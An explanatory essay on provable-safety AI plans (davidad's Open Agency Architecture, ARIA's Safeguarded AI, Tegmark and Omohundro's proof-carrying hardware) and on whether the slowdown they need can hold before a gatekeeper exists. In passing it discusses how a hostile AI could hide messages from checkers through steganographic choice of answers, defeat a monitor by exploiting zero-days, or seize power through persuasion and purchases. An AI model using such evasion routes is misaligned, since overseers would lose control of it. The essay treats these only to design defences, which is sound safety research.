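# Do provable-safety plans need a gatekeeper AI before they can build one?

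## What a gatekeeper is and what a safety guarantee covers

Provable safety is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system may act only after a mathematical proof has shown that the risk of serious harm stays below an agreed limit. The system that enforces this rule is called a gatekeeper. In several published plans, finished gatekeepers would supervise the AI they come with and also help defend against dangerous AI from elsewhere, or help enforce limits on it. The same plans put the finished system years away and call for the development of unsafe AI to slow down in the meantime. This raises the question of who will restrain developers before the system meant to restrain them is finished. The answer depends partly on what a gatekeeper can guarantee, and for which systems.

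David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published the earliest of these plans, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Gabin Kolly explained it in more technical detail, and a *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* followed. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made their own case for provably safe systems. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) turned his draft into a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. The programme went public in April 2024 (The Next Web, 2024), with £59 million to spend over four years (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). It has since shifted its money from gatekeepers towards general tools for verification.

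### The three parts of a guarantee

Most of this work belongs to a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and others named guaranteed safe AI in 2024. A system in this family comes with a numerical bound on its risk and evidence for that bound. Producing these requires three components. The world model mathematically describes the AI's environment, including what is uncertain about it. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are unacceptable and the maximum probability allowed for them. The verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

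A power grid is one example, and ARIA had it in mind from the start. ARIA puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid over 2022/3 at £7 billion. Here the world model would describe power stations, lines, batteries, demand and weather. The specification might cap the probability that an AI controller's decisions injure someone by cutting off supply. The verifier would have to show that a particular controller stays under the cap in that model.

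Developers today mostly rely on testing. They run evaluations, which sample a model's answers to a fixed set of questions and estimate how often it misbehaves, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst output they can, a practice known as red-teaming. Dalrymple objects that a clean result gives little confidence, because later users will try prompts that no tester tried and will chain the model's outputs together in new ways. He wants a bound that covers an infinite family of situations at once. In simplified notation:

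For every starting condition C in the family I: Pr(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

On the grid, C might specify the season, the level of demand and which lines are out for repair. The guarantee differs from testing mainly because it covers every element of I, while a test can only sample from I.

Within each starting condition, there are two further kinds of uncertainty. The world model can attach probabilities to some unknowns, such as tomorrow's wind, which has a forecast. Others, such as a saboteur's moves, have no agreed probabilities. For these unknowns, which the literature calls Knightian, the model lists the possibilities without weighting them, and a cautious guarantee has to hold whichever one turns out to be real. Dalrymple wants one modelling language that handles both kinds.

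### From a draft model to a running controller

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to decide, minute by minute, which power stations run and when batteries charge. In Dalrymple's workflow, developers fine-tune several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available, each for one drafting job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups that have a stake in the grid and turns their decisions into proposed clauses of the specification. Others question grid engineers, read scientific papers or analyse measurements, and propose parts of the world model.

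The proposals are patches, small edits to a shared repository like those programmers use to track changes to code, and people review every one. Every later step depends on these audited documents, so Dalrymple insists on a modelling language that humans can read. He also keeps the drafting models at roughly human level, though he allows that the AI that finally runs the application might be far more capable.

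To make the controller, developers next train another copy of the frontier model with a variant of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) designed to produce a neural network that performs well and is easy to prove things about. They may also prune or compress the network for the same purpose. Another fine-tuned model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification and records what it finds as a proof certificate. A formally verified proof checker then accepts or rejects the certificate.

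When the software rejects a certificate, it can return a counterexample, such as a windless evening on which an interconnector fails and the controller cuts off a hospital. The developers can then add that case to the training data. Only a controller with an accepted certificate goes onto the grid. Even then, Dalrymple leaves the decision to deploy it to a panel of stakeholders, who weigh the expected benefit against the risk that the proof allows.

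Some controllers will be too complicated to certify in advance for all conditions, so the thesis uses a fallback from control engineering. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state after that action. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. This is safe because the verifier established one step earlier that the backup could recover from the current state. The same reasoning applies at every step from the start, as in mathematical induction, so one proof can cover the whole run.

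### Reading a specification

Dalrymple's thesis includes a sample specification. Stripped of some notation, it reads:

Pr(there is a person v whom harm befalls under *AIController* but not under *DoNothing*) < 10⁻⁴

In the grid example, a scenario is one complete way all the unknowns could turn out, including the wind, the demand, and whether a transformer fails at noon. The world model is run twice on the same scenario, once with the AI in charge and once with the AI idle. The scenario counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The specification requires the combined probability of such scenarios to be below 1 in 10,000.

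Under this definition, harm that would have happened anyway does not count, nor does harm that the AI could have prevented but did not. The bound gives a future in which one person is harmed the same weight as one in which a million are. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the period the model covers. If the model covers a single day and the risk is exactly at the limit, the chance that the AI harms somebody over a year of independent days is about 3.6%.

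The formula also depends on its baseline. If "do nothing" means that nobody dispatches any power, the grid collapses in the comparison run and almost everyone is harmed. A reckless controller would then pass easily, because the collapse would have spared few people for it to harm. A sensible specification would have to compare the AI with the existing control room. Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example, and in a revised text of the thesis points to other formal treatments of harm and to decision rules based on regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available choice. These problems don't refute the approach, but they show how much its safety depends on people wording the specification correctly.

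### Why an untrusted AI can look for the proof

The workflow gives the hardest intellectual work to AI systems that nobody has reason to trust. This is tolerable because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and the person checking need not care who solved it. Similarly, a proof certificate is a record that lets a small, simple program confirm a proof that was hard to find.

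Barrier certificates, one of the kinds Dalrymple lists, show how this could work on a power grid. A simpler specification might cap the probability of a blackout at 1 in 10,000. Someone proposes a function B that gives every possible state of the grid a score of zero or more. Every blackout state must score at least 1, and from any other state, with the AI controller running, the expected score one moment later must be no higher than the current score.

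If both properties hold, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most the score of the grid's starting state. Suppose the starting score is 0.0001 but the chance of a blackout is 1 in 1,000. Since a blackout scores at least 1 and no state scores below zero, the average score at the end would be at least 0.001. The average would have risen at least tenfold, violating the second property.

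Finding a suitable B for a national grid controlled by a neural network may be extremely hard. Checking that a given B has the two properties is more mechanical, though not trivial, because the grid has infinitely many states. Dalrymple expects to handle this by dividing the states into finitely many regions and certifying a bound on each. Ammann, the programme's present director, uses the grid to make a similar point in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the thesis. She writes that a closed-form proof that a neural controller keeps a grid stable may be out of reach, while a trained network could serve as the certificate and be far easier to check than to find.

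If the checker is sound, the worst a deceptive or sloppy searching AI can do at this stage is waste time by producing certificates that fail. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that the checker is hard to "reward hack" (satisfy without doing the task) because it requires correctness in all cases, while ordinary software tests cover only some.

This protection does not cover the drafting stage, where AI systems also write much of the world model. No program can check a world model against the world the way it can check a proof. An accidental or deliberate flaw that human reviewers miss at this stage would remain through every later step.

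The revised text also loosens the word "guarantee" a little by accepting evidence weaker than a proof, such as the log of a randomised calculation that would converge on the right probability if it ran for long enough. An inspector can confirm that the log is valid and that its random numbers came from a public source, but can't tell from long-run convergence alone how far off the estimate is when the operator switches the controller on. Dalrymple made the change because he was unsure that full proofs would be feasible, and kept them as the strongest of several levels.

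### What falls outside the guarantee

Since the proof holds relative to the world model, an error in the model can make the guarantee wrong about the real system. If the grid model omits the fact that thousands of rooftop solar units switch themselves off together when the grid's frequency drops, the certificate would still pass its check and the bound would be a true theorem about the model, but the grid could still black out. Dalrymple proposes software that compares incoming data with the model's assumptions during operation and raises an alarm when they conflict. That helps with errors that show up gradually. The backup controller offers limited protection because its own proof also relies on a model, and an omission could make both controllers fail at once.

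Early applications were chosen to keep this problem small. Dalrymple asks for domains that science already understands in principle, that small disturbances do not make unpredictable, and that are difficult mainly because they have many parts. A power grid meets these criteria. Many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI do not obviously meet them, and confidence from a successful grid demonstration would not automatically extend to those risks.

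Even if the model is perfect and the AI does exactly what the specification permits, the specification may leave out something people care about. For example, it may rule out physical harm but allow cuts that always fall on the same poor district. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so these need the most careful human audit. In 2024, Dalrymple warned that a recipe for making AI conform to any specification also works for a malicious one, so he wanted the machine-learning part of the programme to run in a secure facility, with controls on what it released.

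There is also a gap between the proof, which concerns a mathematical function, and the software the grid operator runs on physical chips. Dalrymple listed a tool for turning the verified function into a faithful executable only as a stretch goal. Regulators and other outsiders need some way to know that the certificate belongs to the system that is running.

The most important limit for the question of restraint is that a guarantee covers only the system that the gatekeeper checked. In Dalrymple's revised text, the programme's specifications concentrate on harm arising from within the safeguarded system. Even a very good proof about the British grid controller does not restrain a developer elsewhere who trains a dangerous model and never submits it to a checker.

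### The acute risk period and the slowdown

That developer is why the plans look beyond single applications. *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines the term as the period in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI. Provable-safety plans need only a narrower meaning, the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it.

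The plans address the definition's two conditions in different ways. Gatekeepers, in their wider role, are meant to supply reliable prevention, while a slowdown limits capability. A slowdown is an agreed or imposed limit on building or deploying more powerful AI, up to a full pause. It keeps catastrophic capability out of reach, or in fewer hands, for as long as people observe it. It does not end the acute risk period, because the danger returns when the limit lapses unless something else has replaced it. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped for a replacement in less than 15 years.

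## Why the plans need a slowdown

The plans ask for a slowdown because their backers expect a gatekeeper to take longer to build than dangerous AI. In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the Open Agency Architecture that Dalrymple had proofread. They wrote that carrying out the plan would require the major AI companies to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the plan's central simulation needed a great deal of computing power. They listed this halt among their criticisms of the plan.

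In May 2023 Dalrymple and Segerie also contributed to the prototype roadmap by Turan, Collins and colleagues, who took a more favourable view of the same slowdown. The group expected that formalising and verifying everything might impose an "alignment tax", an extra burden of building AI safely that slows its development. They thought this would probably be a good outcome if all the major labs committed to the plan, because slower progress leaves more time for work on safety and ethics. Without those commitments, some labs might find the burden too great and take a riskier path.

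The plans need a slowdown because the extra safety work delays only the developers who do it. A company that uses its researchers and chips to build a world model falls behind a rival that uses them to build a larger AI model, and the rival may reach dangerous capability while the first company is still checking proofs. The plans therefore need developers who would rather not slow down to agree to do so.

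### The roadmap and its dates

Kolly and Segerie's annex, much of which Dalrymple wrote, contains a four-stage roadmap for the case in which everything goes as fast as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Academics run small proof-of-concept projects |
| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | AI companies start first projects of their own |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Labs formally agree to raise their investment in the architecture together |
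| 4 | By 2029, with talks from 2024 | An international consortium builds it |

The annex describes the labs' agreement in stage 3 as "the critical thing". Getting that agreement would require people with a reputation inside the labs, introductions to chief executives, a public manifesto with famous signatories, and a precise request.

Under the plan, the consortium should credibly exist by 2029 so that the project would "not feel like a slowdown to capabilities accelerationists", meaning people who want AI to advance as fast as it can. Kolly and Segerie likewise say the plan has the advantage of offering governments something easier to pitch than a slowdown. But they also list a halt of a year or more among their criticisms. The plan can include such a halt without feeling like a slowdown only if companies come to see the consortium's system as their next big project, in place of the larger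 models they would otherwise have trained. A company that expects to win the race has little reason to see it that way.

On this schedule, the halt would presumably come in the last stage, when the consortium builds and verifies the full system. The earlier research can go on while everyone else keeps working. Researchers have to finish any remaining preparation during the halt, which makes the halt longer.

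About two years after the post, one of its two authors commented beneath it that the political side was on track and even ahead, since Dalrymple had won ARIA funding and published a manifesto with well-known co-authors. The comment concluded that stage 3 was almost reached. That is generous, because stage 3 calls for a formal arrangement among AI companies, and a grant from a British public agency does not commit any of them to one.

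The technical side looked worse. A large team of mathematicians was still working on the language for the world model, and nobody had produced the toy version scheduled for 2023 in the roadmap, a small video-game world for testing the method. The reviewer's main reason for not recommending such designs to policymakers was the lack of prototypes. The reviewer also found international coordination a bigger bottleneck than expected and thought the plan would probably not succeed in time. According to a later comment under the post, ARIA has since issued a funding call for the gatekeeper workflow in a video game.

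### What takes the time

The world model is the largest item. The full plan needs much more than a model of one power grid, because the AI it certifies would act widely enough to end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie describe roughly a cross between Google Earth and a very accurate video game, written in a formal language. It would have to cover every level from quantum chemistry up. A coarse description of furniture and people may be enough for a robot that tidies a room. If the robot also runs a chemistry experiment there, the model needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, and it has to connect the two descriptions without simulating every molecule in the building.

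To build it, AI systems would go through roughly two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and turn what matters into formal statements. People would then check the result line by line. Where sciences disagree, the competing theories would count among the unknowns with no agreed probabilities. For this, Dalrymple chose infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. Kolly and Segerie knew of no computer simulation that had used it. They also report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood it. Even if better software hides much of the mathematics from chemists and engineers, somebody has to train enough reviewers to read what the AI systems write.

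The safety specification looks shorter, because the plan tries only to exclude catastrophe. Dalrymple compared this to protecting an audience's hearing, which someone who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He was optimistic that a similarly crude rule could keep an AI safe for a few weeks, until something better replaced it. Kolly and Segerie worried that people might keep relying on such a partial rule for decades, while the AI it governs has great influence over the world.

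Part of the work on the specification is also political. The plan has different groups state what they want, then uses a mathematical bargaining method to choose a policy. Software can compute the bargain quickly once the parties and their weights are set. Kolly and Segerie list questions that must be settled first, such as whether the parties should be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how to compare one party's losses with another's gains. An AI system could draft answers in minutes, but governments would still have to accept them.

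### How far verification has come

The remaining work is the proofs. Many neural networks consist of simple units that are either on or off for a given input. A proof about a range of inputs has to allow for every on/off pattern that can occur. If 100 units could each be on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, and no computer can try them one by one.

Verification tools avoid most of that work with a method called branch and bound. The tool first computes a quick, pessimistic estimate of the worst output over the entire range. If that estimate is acceptable, the proof is finished. Otherwise the tool splits the problem, for instance into "unit 17 on" and "unit 17 off", and repeats the estimate on each half. The estimates get tighter with every split, and with luck the tool can discard most branches early.

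Kolly and Segerie wrote that the best verification methods could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Those figures are now out of date. Proofs of this type usually concern one pass through a network, showing, for example, that no tiny change to a particular photograph will make the network mislabel it. The plan most needs a bound on what happens when a controller acts thousands of times in a world that responds to it, which the figures don't measure. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie found that model checking, the automatic search of every behaviour a model allows, still worked only in simple environments for agents of this kind. They were unsure whether researchers could scale it up within a few years.

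By 2026, checking software had fallen behind writing it. In the new thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. She gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. She partly blames proof tools designed for people working one step at a time, and wants a replacement that lets many AI agents work in parallel on proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a proposal for philanthropic funders, similarly argues that current tools suit a very different world from the one expected in a year or two.

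Verification of ordinary software has the longest record of success. About a decade ago, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA showed that formal verification could make software meaningfully secure, and ARIA expects AI to make the process faster and cheaper. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating this was a verified firewall for connections across the open internet. A firewall would be useful, but it is a very small part of what a model of the world has to describe, so much work remains.

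Even a finished proof covers less than a reader may assume. Lean is a programming language in which people can write software and prove theorems about it. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The blogger fed it strange inputs, a technique known as fuzzing, and found a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a Lean program needs to run. The proof did not cover that code. Builders of a gatekeeper would have to verify such supporting layers too, which would take more time, or accept them on trust.

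### The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider

Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In a review under Kolly and Segerie's post, a commenter who had discussed the plan with him called it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. The commenter also doubted that anyone could prove the relevant properties, and that developers would accept the extra burden of the safer approach even if everything else worked. The review proposes a factory in which AI systems build robots as a test case. The commenter thought a proof of safety for such a factory quite implausible, though an AI that cannot do at least this kind of work would be of little use.

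Another commenter asked only for a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running, a far more modest request than a factory. An AI could defeat the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a security flaw that nobody else knows about. To rule this out, the world model would seemingly have to include every such flaw, or engineers would have to verify all the software and hardware. If a verified computer costs much more than an ordinary one, the collider comparison looks doubtful even before anyone has modelled any chemistry.

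The reply in that discussion was that the model need not know every flaw, because it can reject any action that it cannot show to be harmless. Training would then push the AI towards simple actions that are easy to check. This makes the proof easier, but an AI limited to simple actions will do fewer of the jobs people want done. The commenter conceded that guarantees about single actions are easier to get than guarantees about a whole computer, but still doubted that anyone was close to a competitive method. The flaw in Lean's runtime gives this objection some weight, because a program that had already been proved correct relied on that runtime.

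The comparison is also about cost, but the plans are short of time. CERN's council approved the collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. A world model could cost much less than the collider and still take much longer to build than companies would agree to halt.

### Why the builders must be close to AGI

People could not write the world model by hand in any reasonable time, so AI systems have to do most of the drafting. Kolly and Segerie call for models that are nearly AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do most intellectual work about as well as people can). They said the plan was impossible in 2023 but hoped it would become possible in a future period when AI was almost general but not yet too dangerous.

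They were not confident that such a period exists. They estimated that an AI able to write the world model would have to be better than one that can publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But they took the ability to publish there as roughly the threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. If they were right, the first AI able to build the gatekeeper could also help build its own more dangerous successor. They therefore concluded that the plan "demands robust global coordination". They thought a rival plan from OpenAI, which would use AI systems to search for safety methods, was perhaps more realistic, since helping with research seemed easier than modelling the world.

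The halt would therefore come when it is hardest to maintain. A company whose models have almost reached AGI has already spent most of the money needed to get there. If it stops for a year and a rival does not, it may lose everything it invested. The halt also has to leave the strongest models running, because the consortium needs them for the build. It must let these systems formalise chemistry while preventing them, perhaps in the same data centres, from designing new AI.

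Dalrymple argued that companies and governments might still agree. A decision-maker who believes that even the winner of the race faces a serious chance of catastrophe has a motive to join a coalition, especially with a fair account of how its members will govern the result. In 2023 he was more optimistic than some that this belief was already widespread. He also noted that the plan needs several techniques and that different companies are strong in different ones, so a joint programme like the International Space Station would suit it better than a single secret project. These arguments make agreement more attractive to everyone, but each company still gains if it continues while the others stop.

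### Whether AI can shorten the build

One argument against needing a slowdown is that AI progress, which makes the race dangerous, could also make the gatekeeper much faster to build. *Provably Safe AI*, a post in favour of the approach, gives the example of software that lets an AI control an industrial process safely. A team might now spend a year designing, building and testing it. The post suggests that within two years an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon. It advises preparing for those tools rather than putting large efforts into building with the present ones. If work on the whole gatekeeper sped up that much, a halt of a few weeks might be enough.

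The afternoon in this example begins only after somebody has written the specification. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that defining harm and creating a world model are difficult, but adds that detecting harmful actions may not be very hard afterwards and that people need not build the model by hand. Zac Hatfield-Dodds goes further in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the method only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Discussing a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people, he spoke of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A faster theorem prover would help little with this, because the missing knowledge has to come from experiments, some of which take as long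 as cells take to grow.

Suppose a gatekeeper would take ten years to build, and two of those years go to experiments, human review and negotiation that AI does not speed up. If AI makes the other eight years of work a hundred times faster, the total drops to about two years and one month. Making that work a thousand times faster would save less than another month. For a halt of a few weeks to be enough, AI would also have to take over much of the reviewing and testing, but the plans keep human review on purpose.

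Any saving also has to count against the date when the danger arrives. Let D be the date when someone could build dangerous AI, B the date when AI systems able to do most of the construction become available, and t the time that construction then takes. The enforcement gap is the interval between the date when someone could build dangerous AI without restraint and the date when the gatekeeper works:

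Gap = (B + t) − D

If both B and D move from 2032 to 2028 while t stays at three years, the gatekeeper arrives in 2031 instead of 2035, and the gap is still three years. Faster AI progress narrows the gap only if it shortens t or brings B forward more than D.

In ARIA's announcement of November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities his workflow needed to arrive "soon by default", so ARIA stopped choosing a machine-learning team to develop them. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team, because a dedicated team seemed worth much less than when the programme began.

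This is good evidence that AI systems able to use such tools will come sooner than the programme had planned. It is weaker evidence about the gap, because Dalrymple was surprised by the progress of general models, which also bring D forward. He made this connection in the same interview, where he mentioned shorter timelines and said that more actors were becoming capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. The claim also covers only the AI skills. A toolkit, a world model and a specification still have to exist before an AI can use them, and ARIA moved the money it saved into the toolkit. Six months later Ammann reported that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme turned towards making society more resilient, whereas one would expect it to press on with the gatekeeper if progress had clearly been closing the gap.

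Preparation can still reduce t. Funding a modelling language and a library of checked models now, so that they exist before B, would leave less to do afterwards, whatever happens to D.

Early help from weaker AI could do more. With no slowdown at all, the gatekeeper is ready in time only if B + t ≤ D, so the AI that builds it has to arrive at least t before the AI that threatens everyone. That could happen if less capable systems are enough, but not if Kolly and Segerie are right that the builders must already be capable of recursive self-improvement. The reviewer who doubted the collider comparison disagreed with Dalrymple on this question. Dalrymple was much more optimistic about getting useful work out of models that seem quite incapable, and the two differed over whether AI systems from before the middle of 2024 could run a car factory for a year, without people, at more than a tenth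 of normal productivity. The reviewer could not see why this mattered much for the plan, since the builders would have to prove safety either way. But it matters a good deal for the slowdown, because if Dalrymple is right about weaker models, much of the building could start before the most dangerous models exist.

In an undated forum comment (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*), Dalrymple rated the Open Agency Architecture "only about 30% likely to work in time" and said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan.

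## What the gatekeeper is expected to enforce

The years it takes to build a gatekeeper matter most if a slowdown cannot hold without one. Whether it can depends on the gatekeeper's job in the plan, and writers use the word for three jobs: controlling one AI system in one place, letting rivals check that they are all keeping to a shared rule, and defending everyone against dangerous AI that somebody else has built. These jobs need the consent of different people and have very different effects on a developer who refuses to take part.

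### Controlling a single deployment

ARIA's programme announcement described a gatekeeper that keeps AI agents within agreed guardrails "for a given application". On the power grid, the operator has to choose to use the system and the groups with a stake in the grid have to settle its limits, with the AI taking no part in either decision.

A hostile AI might still try to exert influence through answers that pass the check. If 1,024 battery schedules all meet the specification, the AI could send an accomplice a ten-bit message through its choice of schedule, which is called steganography. Nora Ammann suggests, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), requiring a further proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept a limit on how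 much information the choice can carry.

None of this affects a company that never installs a gatekeeper. Dalrymple acknowledged in 2024 that a system's safety matters only if people find the system an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. His programme therefore aimed to attract users by showing a certified system outperforming existing operations in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

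That might persuade a grid operator, who has good reason to pay for reliability, but a company racing to build general AI is harder to persuade. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive.

In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed outlawing AGI without quantitative safety bounds, on the model of the rules for selling drugs. Developers would then need a gatekeeper, or something like it, whether or not they found the product attractive. But the gatekeeper would only produce the evidence, while regulators and courts would enforce the law, and only within their jurisdictions.

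### Certificates between rivals

In 2024 Dalrymple also described the programme's tools as "the platform for a global assurance mechanism", through which different actors could check certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that the systems complied with internationally agreed norms. This was one of his reasons for making the tools open source. A patchwork of patents would get in the way if, say, a laboratory in one country needed a foreign competitor's software to check that competitor's proofs.

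The attraction is that rivals would need little trust in each other, since anyone can run the checker. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could also let a company show that its model has some property without handing the model over. Dalrymple noted that such proofs need a lot of computing power, though less than they used to. In one of Ammann's examples, a developer could prove that a computing cluster had performed no more than an agreed number of operations while training a model. Countries that wanted a slowdown could build a treaty around such certificates to limit the size of training runs.

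Each party would have to agree to the norm and to producing the certificates. If one refuses, the others see that its certificate is missing and must decide how to respond. Ammann writes in her 2026 thesis that a proof is worth only as much as the set of parties "willing to act on it".

A developer could also join and then cheat. Suppose it owns two clusters and declares only one. The certificate for the declared cluster may be accurate while the other cluster trains a model ten times over the limit. A proof about the first cluster can't reveal the second, so somebody has to look for undeclared buildings and chips.

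Andrew Dickson also argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that even an inspector who can see a machine has to know that the proof describes that particular machine, down to its wiring, and that nobody has added a backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which system is replying. Dickson concluded that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection, which he doubted AI companies would accept.

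Ammann replied that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular system, perhaps with the help of governance functions built into the chips. She granted that people would then need to be confident that nobody had tampered with the hardware. This approach would make inspection easier, but certificates between rivals would depend on trusted chips as well as a proof checker.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (August 2024) adds some ideas for international cooperation, including joint workshops and working groups, coordinated funding and arrangements for sharing information. These could help willing countries build a common checker, but they put no pressure on the others.

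### Defence against rogue AI

Defence is the one job in which a gatekeeper would have to deal with people who never agreed to it. Dalrymple's early writing on the subject starts from this job. In *AI Neorealism*, which he wrote before the Open Agency Architecture, he took the central question of existential safety to be how people could best build an AI that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without bringing new catastrophic risks worse than the present ones. He thought building an AI aligned with everything good and beautiful might be a useful subproblem, but was probably not on the critical path.

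He was optimistic that people could negotiate the adoption of a good enough strategy once one became clear, even if it was not competitive in the usual sense. He thought other strategies seemed to require "unrealistic governance victories". In the Open Agency Architecture, he hoped his own plan would be a "strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition", meaning that it would make every member of a group better off and that the group would be strong enough to carry it out. Developers outside the coalition keep the right to refuse, so its system has to prevent catastrophe without their help.

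One reply beneath the post concerned whether people should find ways of trusting AI that don't require them to vet every change to its world model. The writer agreed that it would be better to trust AIs as something like virtuous moral agents, but feared that somebody would build AGI before such plans succeeded, unless people were also planning "an anti-AGI defensive TAI". TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The writer thought people could build this defensive AI with a shallower understanding of normative alignment, which means giving an AI the right values.

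Dalrymple almost certainly wrote this reply. He had promised to post his own questions and answers in the comments, and the reply uses "I propose" when describing the post's ideas. In March 2024 he added a note calling the post largely outdated, so the phrase is evidence of his early thinking, not of ARIA's policy.

The post gives few details of how the defence would work. Dalrymple describes a stop-gap that holds off catastrophe while people work out the deeper philosophy. The founding coalition might limit its top-level policy to some number of decades. In a footnote he mentions an initial period in which the AI is "building planetary-scale infrastructure" and the safety test would count only the effects of the AI's own actions.

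Presumably this infrastructure would protect the world afterwards. Dalrymple doesn't say whether it would shut down other people's data centres, intercept attacks or make the likely targets harder to damage. Only the first would enforce a slowdown, while the other two would be meant to make the results survivable with everybody still free to keep building.

Dalrymple's list of threats in *AI Neorealism* makes the gatekeeper's job very broad. An AI might help a group seize the world, or seize it for itself. It might learn to produce messages that reliably persuade people to adopt its goals. It might also acquire nearly all means of production through a long series of purchases. A defender that checks individual actions for harm would find nothing wrong with any single purchase.

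The last threat he describes is a security dilemma. If new technology favours attackers, and military AI systems can't make credible promises to one another, a country may decide that striking first is safest. A system that can stop anyone else's AI might itself look threatening to a country outside the coalition, which is a reason to want that country's consent even if the plan could technically work without it.

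By 2024 Dalrymple had moved towards protecting targets. He described defence against rogue AIs as "one eventual application" of certified systems and wrote about making civilisation more resilient until the risk from such AIs was acceptable. The prospect of this protection was also meant to make an agreement between the leading players more attractive.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most literal enforcer. The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Such code comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain rules, and Tegmark and Omohundro would pair it with hardware that checks the proof.

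To run an AI program on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, a company would load the program together with a proof that it follows the chip's rules. Tegmark and Omohundro call these rules a provable contract. The chip would check the proof and start the program only if the proof is valid. A higher-level contract would govern how people may change the rules, for example by a set voting procedure. Checking a proof can be simple even when finding it is very hard. One verifier for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of code.

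Nobody could get around the chip's test by stealing a model or downloading an open one, because the chip applies the same test to every program. Tegmark and Omohundro write that breaking the contract would be physically impossible, so compliance would not rest on "fear of sanctions from a court".

They would put similar checks on other machines. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. The AGI, the GPUs, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating, so the group would have to get past every check.

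Developers who cooperate would also have to give up running their best models directly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful certified systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn them into ordinary code with proofs attached. Developers would have to rely on this translation, which nobody can yet produce for a system as large as their best model.

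Permissions could also expire. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with Dalrymple and others, describes the option of deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. It also discusses "mortal" hardware that works only for a limited time. Expiry makes the developer responsible for renewing permission, so a system can be stopped without an enforcer having to notice a violation and step in. An authority could then slow AI development by declining renewals, provided that the developer could not tamper with the chip.

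#### Who would install it, and when

The plan needs someone to build the proof checkers into the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard and a legal requirement that every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware make sure the hardware won't run code without a proof. Their model is drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it sells a medicine. Society would agree on the safety standards, and the hardware would apply them automatically.

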